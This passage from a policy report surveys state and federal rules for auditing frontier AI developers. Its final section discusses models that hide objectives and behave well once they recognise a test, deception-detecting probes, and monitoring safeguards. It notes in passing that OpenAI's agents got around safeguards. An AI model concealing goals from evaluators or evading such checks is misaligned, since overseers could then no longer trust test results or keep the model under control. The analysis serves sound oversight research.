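The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, auditors must register before selling or conducting an audit of the controls an AI company needs to comply with state law. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires auditors to disclose their standards and qualifications, keep their evidence for ten years, and assign competent staff. Registration is not a state endorsement. An auditor's report must list any deficiencies and any gaps in the auditor's access. This would be very useful to a regulator, but the Act does not require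 the auditor to give the report to anyone except the company it audited.

This indirect approach follows several failed attempts to make audits compulsory. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) lists four Californian bills from the previous two years, including SB 53, that lost an audit requirement in the legislature. Trade groups had argued that the AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent" and lacked agreed standards. Their objection had some merit, but the profession is unlikely to grow while no law creates work for it. SB 813 and AB 1405 try to establish auditors first, so that the objection will be harder to make against a later mandate.

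Even a register is expensive compared with what California spends on reading disclosures. The Government Operations Agency estimated that the scheme in a 2025 draft of AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). That is roughly eight to 16 times what the governor proposed spending on Cal OES's AI duties.

### What California's November report recommends

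Newsom issued the executive order on 18 September, nine days after SB 813 became law, as Kuang reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He told agencies to speed up work on both auditing laws and convened four outside experts to recommend further changes. He also asked how companies and the state could shut down a dangerous model.

The resulting report, published on 18 November, would change the system much more than either law. According to the Governor of California, it recommends that:

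- the state, not the companies, set baseline safety standards
- developers undergo independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment
- developers report more kinds of incident
- developers have verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency
- the state be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input

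State-set standards would fill the largest gap in SB 53. A verifier would have something to measure the framework against, and the state could object to a reckless threshold. But writing those standards will take the same scarce expertise as checking frameworks against them.

None of these recommendations is law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing frontier AI, wanted Newsom to call a special session or use existing powers instead of waiting. The legislature has removed audit requirements before, so the recommendations could easily change before becoming law.

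### New York's office and Illinois's audits

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The department has little experience with frontier AI, but it is used to examining companies' internal records. Since 2017 it has enforced cybersecurity rules that give financial firms 72 hours to report an incident, the same deadline RAISE sets for AI developers.

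Large developers must file a statement with the office identifying themselves and their owners, so the state will have a list of the companies it oversees. New York City never had such a list for employers that use hiring algorithms. The office can also write rules, which could matter more than its initial staffing because it may be able to make a vague duty more precise without a new law. For example, a rule requiring developers to list each commitment they weaken would make it much harder for them to do so unnoticed.

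Developers will pay for the office, so it doesn't have to compete with schools and hospitals for state money. If the office cost $10 million a year and ten developers split the bill equally, each would pay $1 million. That is less than 0.2% of each developer's revenue, since the law covers only companies with revenue above $500 million.

Even with funding, the office may not be ready in January, because other employers compete for qualified people. Michael Chen, who worked on the Carnegie report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, has since joined Cal OES, which gives California some of the expertise it lacked. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also worked on the report, has gone to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on it, now works at OpenAI.

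Illinois's SB 315 provides for outside review most directly, by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the version the legislature passed gives the auditor all material reasonably necessary for the job. The auditor must decide whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describe any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls. The state's Attorney General and emergency management agency can see the full report, while the public gets a high-level summary.

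In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, such an auditor could have found out how many OpenAI staff used the model and what safeguards were running, which the Midas Project could not see. But the audit mainly checks compliance, so it could fail to flag a threshold that is set dangerously high.

The Great American AI Act, a federal bill that its sponsors released as a discussion draft in June 2026, would go further. It would require large developers to hire a licensed verifier twice a year to assess whether their frameworks are adequate, as well as whether they have followed them.

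| Arrangement | Is outside review compulsory? | What the reviewer judges | What the public sees | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | The office can review any covered developer | Compliance and soundness | Summaries, where necessary | Fines possible since August 2026 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes, every year | Mainly compliance | A high-level summary | Passed in 2026 |
| New York's office | Developers must file with the office | Depends partly on its future rules | Published frameworks and the office's annual reports | Starts January 2027 |
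| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | Risk or compliance, depending on the job | Auditors' methods and qualifications | Enacted, with deadlines in 2028 and 2029 |
| California's November report | Yes | Compliance with state-set standards | Not settled | Recommendation only |

### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

An auditor who wants another contract has a reason to be lenient. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that tested how much this matters for pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool, and had others re-check some of their readings. Those auditors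 reported much more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the source of the money mattered. It does suggest that a rule against obvious bribery is not enough. SB 813 lets a verifier take payment from the company it assesses if the fee is reasonable and does not depend on the result. This stops a company from paying extra for a favourable report, but it can still switch verifiers the next year. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, a verifier that offended one could lose much of its income.

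AB 1405 adds some protection. Auditors may not evaluate their own work, and someone who had material responsibility for a system at the company within the past year cannot audit it. But legislators weakened one important rule. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it, while the enacted version bars them only from seeking or accepting one during the audit. An auditor could therefore write a favourable report and apply to the company as soon as the audit ends.

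The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a better arrangement, proposed by Anthropic. Governments would fund evaluators directly or organise a common pool of money, so that no evaluator depended on one developer. New York's office will follow a similar principle, because developers pay for it but do not choose who reads their documents.

However, a company can limit an investigation even if the investigators are independently funded. METR and Redwood took no payment for their work on the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI limited the dates and questions they could cover. A legal right to the relevant records, like the one in Illinois's bill, would have helped them more than a different source of funding.

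### When only officials can read the documents

The EU's approach gives officials better documents, but a developer that has sent the full version to the AI Office may feel less need to publish a detailed one. Outsiders would then have little chance of catching a problem that the office missed. Outsiders did much of the useful work in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute and after the Hugging Face attack, and a system that relied entirely on confidential review would lose their help.

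Some secrecy is still necessary. A full account of how a model can help make a weapon might help somebody make one, and a developer will admit more about its security if hackers can't read the answer. It is best to publish the reviewer's conclusions and keep the dangerous details confidential. The AI Office could publish its questions to developers, as the SEC does with its comment letters, after removing anything unsafe to release.

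Anthropic's proposal would go further by having evaluators publish their own reviews of a developer's risk reports. Evaluators would see the unredacted report and say whether the redactions were justified, whether the analysis was rigorous, and whether they disagreed with the developer about the level of risk. Confidentiality rules would protect technical secrets but generally would not stop evaluators from criticising the company. METR has done something similar for Anthropic by agreement, and a law would extend the practice to unwilling developers.

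### Claims that tests cannot settle

Some safety claims may be impossible for any reviewer to verify. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that governments increasingly want evidence that a model has no hidden objectives and will not deceive its developer. Evaluators mostly test a model by giving it tasks and watching what it does, but a model that hides an objective during the test behaves exactly like a model that has none.

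Suppose ten of 100 models have a hidden objective. If testing catches nine of them, 91 models pass, and only one of those, about 1%, has a hidden objective. But if the models recognise the test and behave well, testing might catch only one. Then 99 models pass and nine of them, about 9%, have a hidden objective, which is close to the 10% before testing. Evaluators see more than 90 passes in both cases and may not know which case they are in.

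Hiring more evaluators would not answer this argument, but Seth and Sankarapu limit it to claims that a dangerous property is absent. They accept that behavioural tests work well for showing that a model has a particular ability, or for measuring bias. The argument also doesn't affect much of what the new reviewers would do. An auditor doesn't need to know whether a model has hidden goals to establish whether its developer ran the promised tests, switched on the safeguards, and published an account that matches its records.

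The paper also makes SB 53 sound more demanding than it is. The Act does not require developers to prove that their models have no hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu do distinguish between what satisfies the law and what an outsider could verify, and their criticism concerns the second. They are less careful in listing civil penalties among the provisions legislators dropped after SB 1047, since SB 53 also has fines.

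Defenders of testing point out that regulators approve aircraft and medical devices without absolute proof of safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed regulating frontier AI much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, with regulators able to block releases. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers understand fairly well how aircraft fail, and physics limits what an aircraft can do. Developers have no comparable understanding of their models. They could also design safeguards that would work even if the model were hostile, such as close monitoring and restricted access. That seems more promising, because a reviewer can test a safeguard without determining the model's objectives. The reviewer would still have to assess whether the model could get around the safeguard, as OpenAI's agents did.

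Seth and Sankarapu want evaluators to look inside the model as well. One method uses a "probe", a simple program trained to recognise patterns in a model's internal activity. In one study they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Even a probe this accurate would raise mostly false alarms if deception were rare. Among 100,000 responses of which 100 were deceptive, a probe with a 95% detection rate would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 999. Only about 9% of its warnings would be correct, so somebody would have to check them.

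One proposal is a voluntary trial in which an independent verifier would try to reproduce three kinds of internal evidence on secure hardware and publish the result even if the attempt failed. Current hardware could support some of this for models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The full set of tests is not yet feasible for the largest models, which are the main targets of these laws. Because a developer could train its model to produce reassuring internal patterns, the proposal relies on three kinds of evidence instead of one.

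If the trial fails, Seth and Sankarapu think governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to support. California will face this choice soon if it writes its own safety standards. It could reasonably require a verifier to certify that a developer's monitoring caught a stated share of simulated attacks. If it instead required a certificate that a model had no hidden objectives, an honest verifier would have to refuse, and the developer could look for one willing to sign.
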